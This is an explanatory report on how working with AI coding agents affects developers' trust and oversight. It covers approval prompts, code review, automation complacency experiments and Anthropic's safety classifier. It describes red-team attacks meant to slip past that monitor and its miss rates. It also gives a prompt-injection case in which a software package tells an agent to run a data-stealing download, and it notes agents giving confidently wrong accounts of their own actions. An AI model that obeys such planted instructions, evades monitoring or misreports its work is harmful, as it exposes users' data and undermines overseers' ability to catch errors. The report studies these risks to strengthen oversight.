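# How daily work with AI systems affects developers' trust in them and oversight of them

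## What oversight of an AI collaborator requires

Software engineers at the leading AI companies now do much of their work through coding agents, AI systems that plan a task, edit files, run commands and test code with little step-by-step direction. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that its developer, Anthropic, merged into its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, put the AI-generated share of that company's new code at 75%, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). The engineers say what they want and decide whether to accept the result. Some of what they accept is used to build and test successor models, so a mistake they miss can affect the systems they work with later.

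Oversight means supervision by a person with the authority to change what a system does or undo its effects. In software work, the amount of oversight depends on what that person can see and decide between the first request and the release.

### From request to release

Suppose a company needs a small function that calculates a member's balance from a list of approved, refunded and cancelled charges, and the code it gets ignores refunds instead of subtracting them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) set programmers a task of this kind with an agent whose code had the same fault.

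Much oversight happens when developers delegate a task, before the agent has written anything. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at one large technology company. Some set limits in advance, such as a list of things the agent must never delete, and many drafted a plan with the agent. An engineer reading a plan for a billing function can ask where it handles refunds, split the job into smaller pieces, or write the crucial lines by hand. Several interviewees took a good plan as evidence of good work, though an agent may depart from its plan.

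While the agent works, the engineer can usually follow a log of its actions and its written reasoning, and can stop it at any point, but the interviewees rarely did. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the interviewees handed over small tasks that finished quickly. That explanation does not apply to long tasks. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, describes a team at OpenAI whose agent, Codex, regularly works on a single task for more than six hours, often while the engineers are asleep. The written reasoning is also an unreliable guide to what happened. One interviewee estimated that the agent's explanations of its actions were wrong about a tenth of the time, and were stated just as confidently when they were wrong.

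A permission prompt shows the user an action the agent proposes, such as running a command, which the user can allow or refuse. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore had a vendor replace one prompt with a clearly dangerous command during the sessions of 1,053 paid testers. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while an automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, and engineers at work may do better than the testers, who had no codebase of their own to lose.

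According to Anthropic's documentation, new interactive sessions in current versions of Claude Code start in a mode where a second model, the classifier, reviews actions before they run, in place of the engineer. Anthropic warns against treating this as a replacement for review of sensitive operations. For the billing function, it would make no difference whether the engineer or the classifier answered the prompts, because making an edit that leaves out refunds is a harmless action, even though the resulting code calculates the wrong amount.

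Tests come next, and the engineer mostly sees whether they pass. A person still has to decide whether they test the right thing. Here, a test with a cancelled charge would pass, but one with an approved charge and an equal refund would fail because the balance should be zero. An error like this, which passes the available tests and shows only on inspection or a targeted check, is a silent defect. Some of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated passing tests as a guarantee of correct code, and one argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, nobody would need to look at the code. That position is coherent, but it relies entirely on the tests, which agents often write too. On Lopopolo's team, Codex wrote both the code and the tests. The same misunderstanding about refunds can then affect both the function and the test that should have exposed it.

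The finished work is submitted as a pull request, a proposed change to a shared codebase that can be reviewed before anyone merges it. In code review, a person or tool other than the author examines the change. A reviewer can see the altered lines, the description and the test results, and can approve the change, ask for a revision or close it. Chung and Hassan (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, reconstructed the histories of 29,585 pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub, most of them from April to September 2025. They found that 90.3% of pull requests made with GitHub's Copilot agent went through a recorded review, while 76.5% of those made with OpenAI's tools went straight from development to merge. Each repository's rules account for some of this difference, and the contrast partly reversed within repositories that used both types of tool. A recorded review is also weak evidence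 of scrutiny, because a thirty-second approval and a careful reading produce the same record. The reviewer may even be the agent that wrote the code. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reported on a survey sponsored by a code-review vendor, in which 47% of the engineers and managers said their organisations have agents review code those agents wrote.

In Chung and Hassan's data, people almost always did the merging, which makes a change part of the shared code. Automated accounts performed only 54 merges, 0.24% of the total, and a person had completed a review before 33 of those. For the other 21, the log records which account performed the merge but not who made the decision. Chung and Hassan distinguish endorsement, the clear acceptance of a particular change, from accountability, the responsibility for the code afterwards. A team can be accountable for code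 that none of its members endorsed. Lopopolo's team works in nearly this way, since human review of pull requests is optional and the agents often merge their own. The team worked on one product, with three engineers at first and seven later, so its practice doesn't show how OpenAI as a whole works.

After release, engineers can watch error logs, performance figures and complaints, and can withdraw the change or order a repair. Lopopolo defends merging quickly because, when agents produce far more than people can attend to, mistakes are easy to correct and waiting holds up too much work. This argument works for faults that monitoring detects and a repair can undo. But a wrong balance doesn't cause a crash, so the first person to notice a missing refund may well be the member who was owed it.

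### Trust, reliance and taking part

Trust is a person's belief that a system will do its task well. Reliance is acting on a system's output without doing or checking the work oneself. Researchers measure trust, an attitude, by asking people about it, and reliance, a behaviour, by observing what they do. An engineer can distrust an agent and still merge its code unread because a deadline is an hour away. Careful checking can also have little to do with distrust. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues read and approved every line because coworkers make decisions that depend on someone knowing exactly how the code works.

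Trust and oversight are connected. In their 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, Lee and See argue that trust guides how much people rely on automation when understanding it completely is impractical. This applies to a codebase that grows faster than anyone can read it. Calibration is then what matters, meaning how well a person's trust in the system, or confidence in themselves, matches how often each is right.

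Human-factors researchers distinguish two ways that reliance on automation goes wrong. Automation complacency is monitoring an automated system less closely than its actual failure rate and the stakes warrant. Automation bias is following the system's recommendation, or missing a problem it didn't flag, instead of weighing other evidence. For example, a developer reviewing an AI-written billing function would show complacency by never opening it, and bias by opening it but looking no further than the passing tests. Skimming a throwaway prototype is neither, because a mistake in it would do little harm.

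Oversight is effective when it finds and corrects the errors that matter. An engineer can take part all afternoon, writing prompts, rerunning an example and clicking "approve", without asking how the code handles refunds. Dissanayake and colleagues therefore distinguish effective oversight from perceived oversight (feeling thorough) and behavioural oversight (visibly checking). Their example is asking the same agent to "check the code", which looks like verification but adds no independent judgement about where the code might fail.

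### Four components of critical distance

Critical distance is the ability and willingness to judge a system on evidence it did not supply, and to overrule it. The idea draws on a philosophical account by Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), who argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold. The person needs causal power (the ability to make a relevant difference), epistemic access (sufficient knowledge of the situation), self-control (which includes staying attentive), and fitting intentions (wanting to do the job properly). The list is based on conceptual argument rather than experiments. For daily work with coding agents, the conditions can be regrouped as attention, the ability to detect errors, independent evidence, and the freedom to say no.

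Whether an engineer looks at the relevant thing at all depends partly on the job. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, where so little happens that a normal person's mind wanders and oversight fails without anyone being lazy. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) says that designers of oversight jobs should aim to make the work motivating.

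Reviewing an AI system's work does little good if the reviewer would not recognise a fault. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues about shipping a feature in Go, a programming language that had been unfamiliar to them a month earlier. The developer had reviewed every line, and the code "looked legit". They paid full attention but may not have been able to detect errors, and a record of the review would not show whether they could.

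Overseers need independent evidence as well as knowledge, because even an expert may have only the agent's own account to go on. The agent's plan, summary and tests can all repeat the same misreading. A balance worked out by hand from a real member's charges doesn't depend on the agent's interpretation, so it can't repeat that mistake. Another developer in the same interviews asked two different agents the same question and felt safer when they agreed, which is reasonable only to the extent that the two tend to make different mistakes. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who see a system's output first become selectively aware of information that agrees with it, so an engineer who decides beforehand what the function should return is better placed to judge the result.

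Being free to say no means having both the power and the motive to do so. Sterz and colleagues write of "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to make a difference, such as a stop button that does not work or an objection that the organisation ignores by default. Software teams create one, for instance, when they hold a review after the release date is fixed. Roles can also conflict, as when the engineer who promised a feature is the one who ought to hold it back. Even accountability can backfire, because some people will let the system's output stand if they have to file a report to justify overriding it.

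### Counting the errors that escape

Weaker checking does not always mean more errors in the finished product, because the quality and the volume of the agent's work change too. A simple formula makes this visible. It is an illustration, with invented numbers, and not a result from the literature:

escaped errors = N × p × (1 − c × d)

Suppose there are N changes and a share p of them contain one error each, so N × p errors enter the process. People inspect a share c of the changes, and an inspection finds an existing error with probability d. Inspection therefore catches a fraction c × d of the errors and misses the rest. Attention mostly determines c, while skill and independent evidence determine d. The formula counts every error found as an error stopped, which assumes that people are free to reject changes.

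| | N | p | c | d | Errors made | Errors escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close checking, modest volume | 100 | 10% | 0.9 | 0.5 | 10 | 5.5 |
| Weaker checking, better code, high volume | 800 | 2% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 16 | 13.4 |
| The same, with better code still | 800 | 0.5% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 4 | 3.4 |

With close checking, 55% of errors escape, and with weaker checking, 84% do. In the middle row, an average change is far less likely to carry an uncaught error than at the start (1.7% against 5.5%), but the total number of uncaught errors more than doubles because there are eight times as many changes. In the bottom row, checking is just as weak, yet fewer errors escape than at the start. The team with weaker checking ships more errors than the careful team did only when its error rate is above about 0.8%. An observer who knew only that engineers had stopped reading most changes could not tell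 whether a company's error rate was above that level.

The formula also assumes that people choose what to inspect without regard to risk. If they inspect the changes most likely to be wrong, they catch more than c × d implies. This assumption is easy to correct, but three other difficulties are harder to resolve.

Errors may be correlated. An error rate of 0.5% could mean four unrelated errors in 800 changes, or a one-in-200 chance that the same flaw runs through all 800. The average is the same, but the risk is very different. Shared flaws can occur in practice, since Lopopolo reports that Codex copies patterns already in the repository, including poor ones. A reviewer with independent evidence has hundreds of chances to spot a repeated flaw, and finding it once can lead to fixing every copy. But a reviewer who shares the author's misunderstanding, as another instance of the same model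 might, has a d close to zero for that flaw however many changes it reads.

A count of errors also ignores how much harm each one does. When Anthropic had a model grade harmful actions in real sessions on a scale from 0 to 10, overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. Anthropic says its classifier stopped an attempt inside the company to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (the units in which a computing cluster runs its jobs), with deletions queued that would have destroyed hundreds of GPUs' worth of training in progress. A team that lets 3.4 errors through is worse off than one that lets 13.4 through if one of the 3.4 is like that. For such actions, the average number of errors let through matters less than whether anyone can stop or reverse them.

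Finally, errors may be deliberate. An attacker may plant instructions in material that the agent reads, or the model may have aims of its own. The formula treats p and d as separate quantities, but an attacker or model that wants a harmful change to pass will put it where inspection is weakest, so the two are linked. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions to find out what Anthropic's classifier would miss. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%, though Anthropic cautions against reading either figure as the miss rate on real traffic. Likewise, a detection rate measured on ordinary bugs is a poor estimate of the rate for bugs designed to escape notice. Anthropic also raises the possibility that rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their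 successors, becoming more frequent and less well understood. In that case, p for the next round of work would depend on what escaped detection in this one, and a formula that treats each round separately would understate the danger.

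## Why people watch reliable automation less closely

As a coding agent improves, its users tend to inspect a smaller share of its work. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, saw the same tendency in simulated cockpits decades before coding agents existed. They still disagree about how much of this tendency is a lapse and how much is a sensible use of time.

### How a run of successes reduces checking

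Checking takes time and pays off only when there is an error to find. Let p again be the share of changes that contain an error, and d the chance that a check finds it. If a check takes k minutes and an escaped error costs L minutes to put right later, checking is worth the time only if

p × d × L > k

If a check takes 5 minutes and finds half of all errors, and an error that gets through uses up 300 minutes, checking saves time on average when more than one change in 30 contains an error.

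The developer doesn't know p and has to estimate it from experience. If they start with no idea of the failure rate, a standard estimate, Laplace's rule of succession, puts the chance of failure after n successes in a row at 1/(n + 2). That is 10% after 8 successes, one in 30 after 28, and 1% after 98. With these invented numbers, a developer who has seen 28 clean changes gains nothing on average by checking the next one. Hardly anyone does this calculation at work, but people do describe paying less attention once a system seems reliable. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI before their experiment with a faulty coding agent, and one said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

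People then turn their attention to other things. One interviewee scrolled through YouTube while Codex worked in the background, and another gave an agent a prompt, did something else and came back only to look at what it had built. When a rare failure occurs, the person is busy with something else and will miss it unless something alerts them.

Missed errors also distort a developer's estimate of how often the AI fails, because the developer remembers them as successes. If checks find only half of all errors, the developer counts the other half as successes. Once the developer stops checking, every error without visible symptoms counts as a success. The estimated failure rate then keeps falling, whatever the true rate is, until an error does visible damage.

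People can come to monitor reliable automation less closely without deciding to trust it. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes a computer simulation of a human operator based on neural network principles. The simulation reproduces the decline in monitoring and the effects of task complexity and variable reliability. This suggests that ordinary learning could be enough to explain these effects, though a model that fits known results may still be wrong about how they arise in people.

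### The founding experiments

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first evidence that automation could impair monitoring in this way. Forty people each used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The routine's reliability, the percentage of malfunctions it detected, stayed high or stayed low for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

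After about 20 minutes, participants using automation with constant reliability caught roughly a third of its failures, while those using automation with variable reliability caught about four-fifths. Some of the constant-reliability automation was consistently poor, so its steadiness, and not only its quality, affected how well people monitored it. The effect also depended on people having other tasks to do. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was.

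In *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, Bailey and Scerbo (2007) studied how well people monitor automation as its reliability approaches that of real equipment. In two experiments, participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. One test was whether they would detect a single automation failure over three sessions. As reliability rose, participants trusted the system more and monitored it less well. Their monitoring also declined as they gained experience with the system, and it was poorest on the more demanding displays.

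Bailey (2004) describes a matching pair of experiments in the dissertation *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, and adds that people who reported more trust and confidence in automation monitored it less well overall. Trust may not be the cause, because higher reliability raises trust and lowers monitoring, so trust and poor monitoring can occur together even if neither affects the other.

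Neither pair of experiments, as described, compared these people with others who had no automation. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) made that comparison, and *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes a matching experiment in detail. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching for events. They had to press the correct button whenever their aircraft passed a point on the map or a gauge entered its red zone, where it stayed for ten seconds. There were 100 events in all, spread over eight trials of just over eight minutes each.

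Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The experimenters had told these students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Skitka calls these omission errors, failures to respond because the aid didn't raise an alarm. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although a glance at the gauges or map would have shown they were wrong. These are commission errors, and almost a quarter of the aided students made all six.

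According to the abstract of the 1999 article, people without automation outperformed those with it. In Skitka's report, this is true of the events on which the aid failed, but the aided students did better over the whole session. The means in the report allow a fuller comparison, in which the unaided group's score on the six wrong-instruction events can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Events | Correct with aid | Correct without aid |
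|---|---|---|---|
| Aid worked | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid led students to give about 11 more correct responses when it worked and about 6 fewer on the 12 events where it failed. If all errors are equally serious, the students were better off with the aid. They were worse off if an error on a failure event is more than about 1.8 times as serious as an ordinary error.

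Students who agreed more strongly afterwards that the aid had let them off-load responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66). Excessive trust explains these errors less well. The students underrated the aid, estimating that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%, but they still acted on its mistakes.

### Complacency and bias as one problem of attention

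In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research on complacency in people who monitor automated systems and automation bias in people who take advice from them. They argued that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. People make omission errors when they don't check a gauge because no alarm has sounded, and commission errors when they act on the system's advice without checking the gauge or without taking in what it shows. When nothing bad follows, the habit of not checking grows stronger, which the review likened to "learned carelessness".

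Commission errors might instead happen because people read the gauges, see the conflict and side with the computer because they think computers are more accurate. Skitka tested this by telling 70 students what both sources showed, so they didn't need to check the gauges. The students imagined flying an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed the other engine failing. In each of 18 versions of the problem, they were told how reliable each source was and asked which engine they would shut down. Most students chose the more reliable source, and the average score was 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer).

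Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had acted without checking the gauges, rather than considering them and then dismissing them. The result supports an attentional explanation, though a student choosing between two engines on paper doesn't have a pilot's workload and may reason better because of that.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that expertise offers only limited protection against complacency and bias, as we would expect if the cause is where people direct their attention. They found both in experts as well as novices, and reported that simple practice doesn't remove complacency. Wrong advice from decision-support software makes radiologists at every level of experience less accurate when they read mammograms, although the less experienced seem more likely to follow it. Mosier and colleagues found that more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors. Bainbridge's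 essay "Ironies of automation" raises the further problem that supervising a machine gives people less of the practice they need to step in.

Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which is slightly too strong. In a second simulator experiment, Skitka had 144 students work alone or in pairs after one of three kinds of training. One group learned that they could verify the aid's instructions, another that they had to, and a third learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half the participants also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

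Students who had learned about the errors followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those who had learned only that they could verify them. Telling students that they must verify made no reliable difference (3.31), and neither did the on-screen reminder or a second crew member. None of these measures reduced omission errors, in which people miss a problem that the aid fails to report. The published article, *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000), reports the same pattern for the two kinds of error. Attention can explain it, since a wrong instruction gives a trained person something to question, but nothing prompts them to check when the aid is silent.

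Asking people to watch constantly is not a solution either. *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, a commentary that draws on psychology and neuroscience, argues that people cannot be perfectly vigilant. Inattention may also not be the only cause of missed problems. Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the term "over-reliance" because it suggests a single fault in the user, when several mechanisms can make people miss things when using a computer aid. Organisations that assume over-reliance tend to respond with training or new procedures, which address only some of the causes.

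### Rare targets

People's tendency to miss rare things, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect, also occurs without automation. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. Searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

People can miss a much larger share of targets when the targets are rarer still. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of trials from a game in which players search luggage for illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They were sensitive to the frequency of each kind of item, so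 looking hard for the common ones didn't stop them missing the rare ones.

Searchers who rarely find a target seem to demand more evidence before reporting one and to give up sooner when they haven't found one (Cox, 2026, *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*). Demanding more evidence reduces both false alarms and correct detections. Some misses are just hasty responses, which people can catch if they are allowed to correct their last answer.

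If this effect carries over to code, d falls along with p, whereas the formula for when checking is worthwhile treats d as a fixed property of the reviewer. A reviewer who opened every change would then still find a smaller share of the errors as errors became rarer. The effect may not carry over, because searching an image for a known object is much simpler than reading a program for a fault that could take any form.

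### When less checking is the right amount

In *Attention and complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki disputed whether the experiments showed complacency at all. They noted that an operator with several instruments can look at only one at a time. The best strategy is to check each as often as its rate of change and the consequences of missing something justify, which means checking a system that seldom fails only occasionally. An operator who does this perfectly will still sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs, so a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. To show it, researchers must work out how often operators should check, measure how often they actually do, and find that they check too rarely.

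The objection applies strongly to Bailey and Scerbo's experiments. Higher reliability lowers p, and a more demanding display raises k, the effort a check takes. Longer experience without a failure gives people more reason to believe that p is low. The inequality at the start therefore implies that even a perfectly rational operator would check less in all three cases. A good sampling strategy might also easily miss a single failure over three sessions. The experiments show that people often miss rare failures, which matters for cockpit design, but they don't show that participants should have checked more often.

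Searchers who miss rare targets can make a similar defence. To keep the total cost of errors as low as possible, an ideal observer should report a target only when the evidence is at least this many times likelier with a target present than without one:

((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Here p is the share of images that contain a target. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the required ratio rises from 1 when half the images contain a target to 99 when 1% do, so the searcher is right to demand more evidence. But if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, as it might be with a bomb or a tumour, the required ratio at 1% is 1 again, and the searcher's extra caution about reporting targets is a mistake.

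The results of the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues are harder to explain as optimal behaviour. We would expect a rational operator to closely watch a system that is consistently unreliable, but keeping reliability constant reduced detection even when reliability was low. However, the experiment measured how many failures people detected, not how often they looked.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tries to supply the missing standard. It assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation and calculates which has the lowest. The best strategy was the same whatever the automation's reliability, so in that simulation high reliability did not justify monitoring less. Applied to data from earlier experiments, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently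 than others. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient. Neither side of the dispute would have predicted both that these participants fell short of the standard and that they moved towards it.

Skitka's results are the hardest to defend as good sampling. The aid failed fairly often, on 12 of 100 events, and the students knew that the gauges were always right. An optimal sampler would also gain something by looking away from the gauges, but the aided students were no better than the others at tracking the target, the task that demanded most of their attention. Still, whether they sampled badly depends on the consequences of an error. A missed gauge may have had none for undergraduates earning course credit, though the same behaviour would be much harder to justify in a real cockpit.

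Developers who check little aren't necessarily complacent either, but a good record doesn't prove that they check enough, because some failures may be too rare to have happened yet. When L is very large, as with a deleted production database, checking can be worthwhile even at error rates far too low for a developer to estimate from a few hundred changes.

### What carries over to language models

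Supervising a coding agent resembles the simulator tasks in the ways that seem to matter most. Developers have other work to attend to, most results are right, and many failures raise no alarm. In the controlled experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that produced correct code, a silent defect, or a defect that made the checks fail. They readily identified faulty work when the failure was visible, but often missed silent defects and remained confident. This looks much like an omission error, with the automated checks in place of Skitka's aid. But everyone in the experiment worked with the agent, so the results cannot show how many of the same defects people would have missed in a colleague's code.

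Developers may also be careful about one part of an agent's work and careless about another. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command, without close review. A survey of volunteers can't establish how common this is among developers generally, but it suggests that complacency is not simply a trait that some people have and others lack.

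Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of concerning practices, approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. The simplest explanation is that warnings don't work, which would fit Skitka's findings about instructions. Alternatively, heavy users of agents may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions.

Reviewing code differs from monitoring a cockpit in several ways. A developer can usually read code at leisure, whereas Skitka's students had ten seconds to notice a gauge, so the limits of continuous vigilance matter less in code review. But checking is harder in other respects, because open-ended software has no equivalent of the instrument the students could glance at to settle any doubt, which they knew to be accurate. The reviewer may have to work out the correct result before looking for departures from it. That raises k and lowers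 d. A developer who weighs the effort of checking against its benefits will therefore check less than the students should have, even if the agent fails just as often.

A coding agent also explains its answers, whereas Skitka's aid only announced an event and recommended a response. In the engine scenario, students chose well because the experimenters showed them the contrary evidence and told them how much weight to give it. A developer who has a fluent explanation and no contrary evidence is in a worse position. The explanation can help if it exposes a false assumption, but it can also make further investigation seem unnecessary.

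Another difference is that an agent's ability is uneven across tasks. This undermines the estimate behind the decision to stop checking, because Laplace's rule assumes that every task has the same chance of failure. Ninety-eight good web forms are weak evidence about the ninety-ninth task if that task is a payment system that must handle simultaneous withdrawals. Variable reliability kept people alert in the 1993 experiment, but the malfunctions there showed on the display. When an agent's failures are silent defects, its reliability can vary a great deal while the developer sees only successes.

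The automation in these experiments kept the same design, even when its reliability alternated. AI companies, however, replace their models every few months, and a new version may make fewer mistakes overall but also make some that the old one never did. After each change, a developer's estimate of p is partly based on a system that is no longer in use, so it makes sense to check more closely for a while. Two hours in a simulator is too short to show whether people do this, so researchers would need records of the same developers over months of work.

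## How developers' trust and checking change with use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares newer and experienced Claude Code users, using records from late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic can link the sessions of a single account, which lets it track how developers' habits change as they use the agent more. The paper looks at whether users turn on full automatic approval, which lets the agent act without asking, and whether they interrupt the agent in the middle of a turn. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.

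### Approving less and interrupting more

Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the AI more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% among users with around 10 sessions.

Anthropic interprets the difference between new and experienced users as a change in how they supervise the agent. New users who approve each action can reject a bad one before it runs, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run, watch it, and step in when something goes wrong. A more worrying interpretation is that experienced users have grown complacent, no longer look at individual actions, and interrupt mainly when a problem is obvious.

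Interruptions could have risen without anyone becoming more watchful. Suppose that, regardless of experience, people who approve actions by hand interrupt 1% of turns and people on automatic approval interrupt 21%. If the share of turns on automatic approval then grows from 20% to 40%, the overall interruption rate rises from 5% to 9%. The 1% and 21% rates are invented, but they show that the whole increase could come from people switching from refusing approval to interrupting the agent. The example doesn't show whether interruptions catch what the approval prompts would have caught.

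Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In the largest group, 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. In 7%, users had all the help they needed, and in another 7%, they wanted to take the next step themselves. So only a minority of interruptions clearly involved correcting the agent, and the count also includes users who looked back, found Claude frozen and stopped it.

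Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that Claude Code's default at the time pushed newcomers towards approving each step. Selection could also affect the automatic-approval figures. They cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day. These users are unusually keen, and others who had bad experiences with automatic approval may have left before reaching that point.

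Anthropic's own staff intervened less often as 2025 went on, from 5.4 times per session in August to 3.3 in December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. People have less to correct when an agent fails less often, so this decline is no better a measure of attention than the customers' increase.

Knowledge of the task matters as well as familiarity with the tool. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to rate how well users understood their tasks in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A typical prompt from a novice led to about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for an expert. Sessions ended in "verified success" 15% of the time for novices and 28–33% of the time for users rated intermediate or higher. This suggests that people who understand the task can delegate more and still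 get better results. However, passing tests and committed code counted as evidence of success, and code with an unnoticed defect can still pass tests and be committed. Correcting Claude also counted as a sign of expertise, so the rating depended partly on how the session went.

To tell whether users are monitoring an agent or have become complacent, researchers would have to know what the agent was doing when users stepped in and when they didn't. They could plant harmless faults in real sessions and follow the same people for months on tasks of similar difficulty.

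| Measurement | If users have moved to monitoring | If users have become complacent |
|---|---|---|
| Interruptions on turns with a planted fault, compared with ordinary turns | Much more frequent, even when the fault has no obvious symptom | More frequent only when the fault is conspicuous |
| Timing of the interruption | Before the fault does damage | After a test fails or the agent stalls |
| Share of faults the same person catches as experience grows | Steady or rising | Falling |

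Even without such data, Anthropic argues from its study that rules requiring people to approve every action would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". That could be right under either interpretation if approving actions one at a time provides little protection.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Code would stop asking for most approvals by default. Users were approving 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic took this as a sign that many of them clicked through by reflex.

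The overall approval rate is almost no evidence of how vigilant users are. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would refuse all the dangerous ones, and someone as inattentive as Anthropic's paid testers would refuse 13.6% of them. If the two treat harmless prompts alike, their overall approval rates will differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Nearly all of the 3% of prompts that users refuse would then be harmless commands they didn't want. The 39% rejection rate for plans is just as hard to interpret, since sending a plan back is a normal way of refining it. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier approval rate of 93%. If the figures are comparable, the refusal rate has fallen from 7% to 3%, but even attentive users would refuse less often as models improved.

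The experiment with the testers is better evidence because the researchers knew which command was dangerous. Early in a session, testers refused about 17% of such commands, and after 50 or more prompts they refused about 5%. This drop is consistent with repetition dulling attention, although testers who click quickly may also be the ones who get through 50 prompts. Fatigue can explain only part of the failure, because about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even near the start.

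Anthropic also had the classifier judge the same commands. The classifier blocked 800 that the testers approved, and the testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. Requiring a tester's approval as well as the classifier's would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Anthropic did not override a default mode that users had already set, though it might ask them once whether to switch. Users who had chosen to skip the checks would therefore get a check only if they switched modes.

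Other parts of Anthropic's case are weaker. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users chose their own mode, and flagged sessions are not a random sample, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because customers use an agent more when it runs for longer. In the same announcement, the company reports that teams using the classifier ship about 25% more pull requests and says the classifier makes it more practical to leave models running for hours.

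Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI tools, agrees that the classifier is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he is concerned that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also worries about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Anthropic reported that none of 720 such attacks succeeded against three of its models in tests it commissioned from Trajectory Labs, but Willison wants more independent confirmation. One worrying case is a software package whose instructions tell the agent that, before running the tests, it should download some files with a program that actually steals data. The command looks like ordinary setup, and a person asked to approve it could easily do so too. Willison prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm, which works even if neither the user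 nor the classifier notices an attack.

Some of the people who build Claude Code have stopped approving its actions manually. In a conversation that Willison published, Thariq Shihipar, a member of the team, said, "I don't even remember pressing yes and allow."

### Careful with code, less careful with actions

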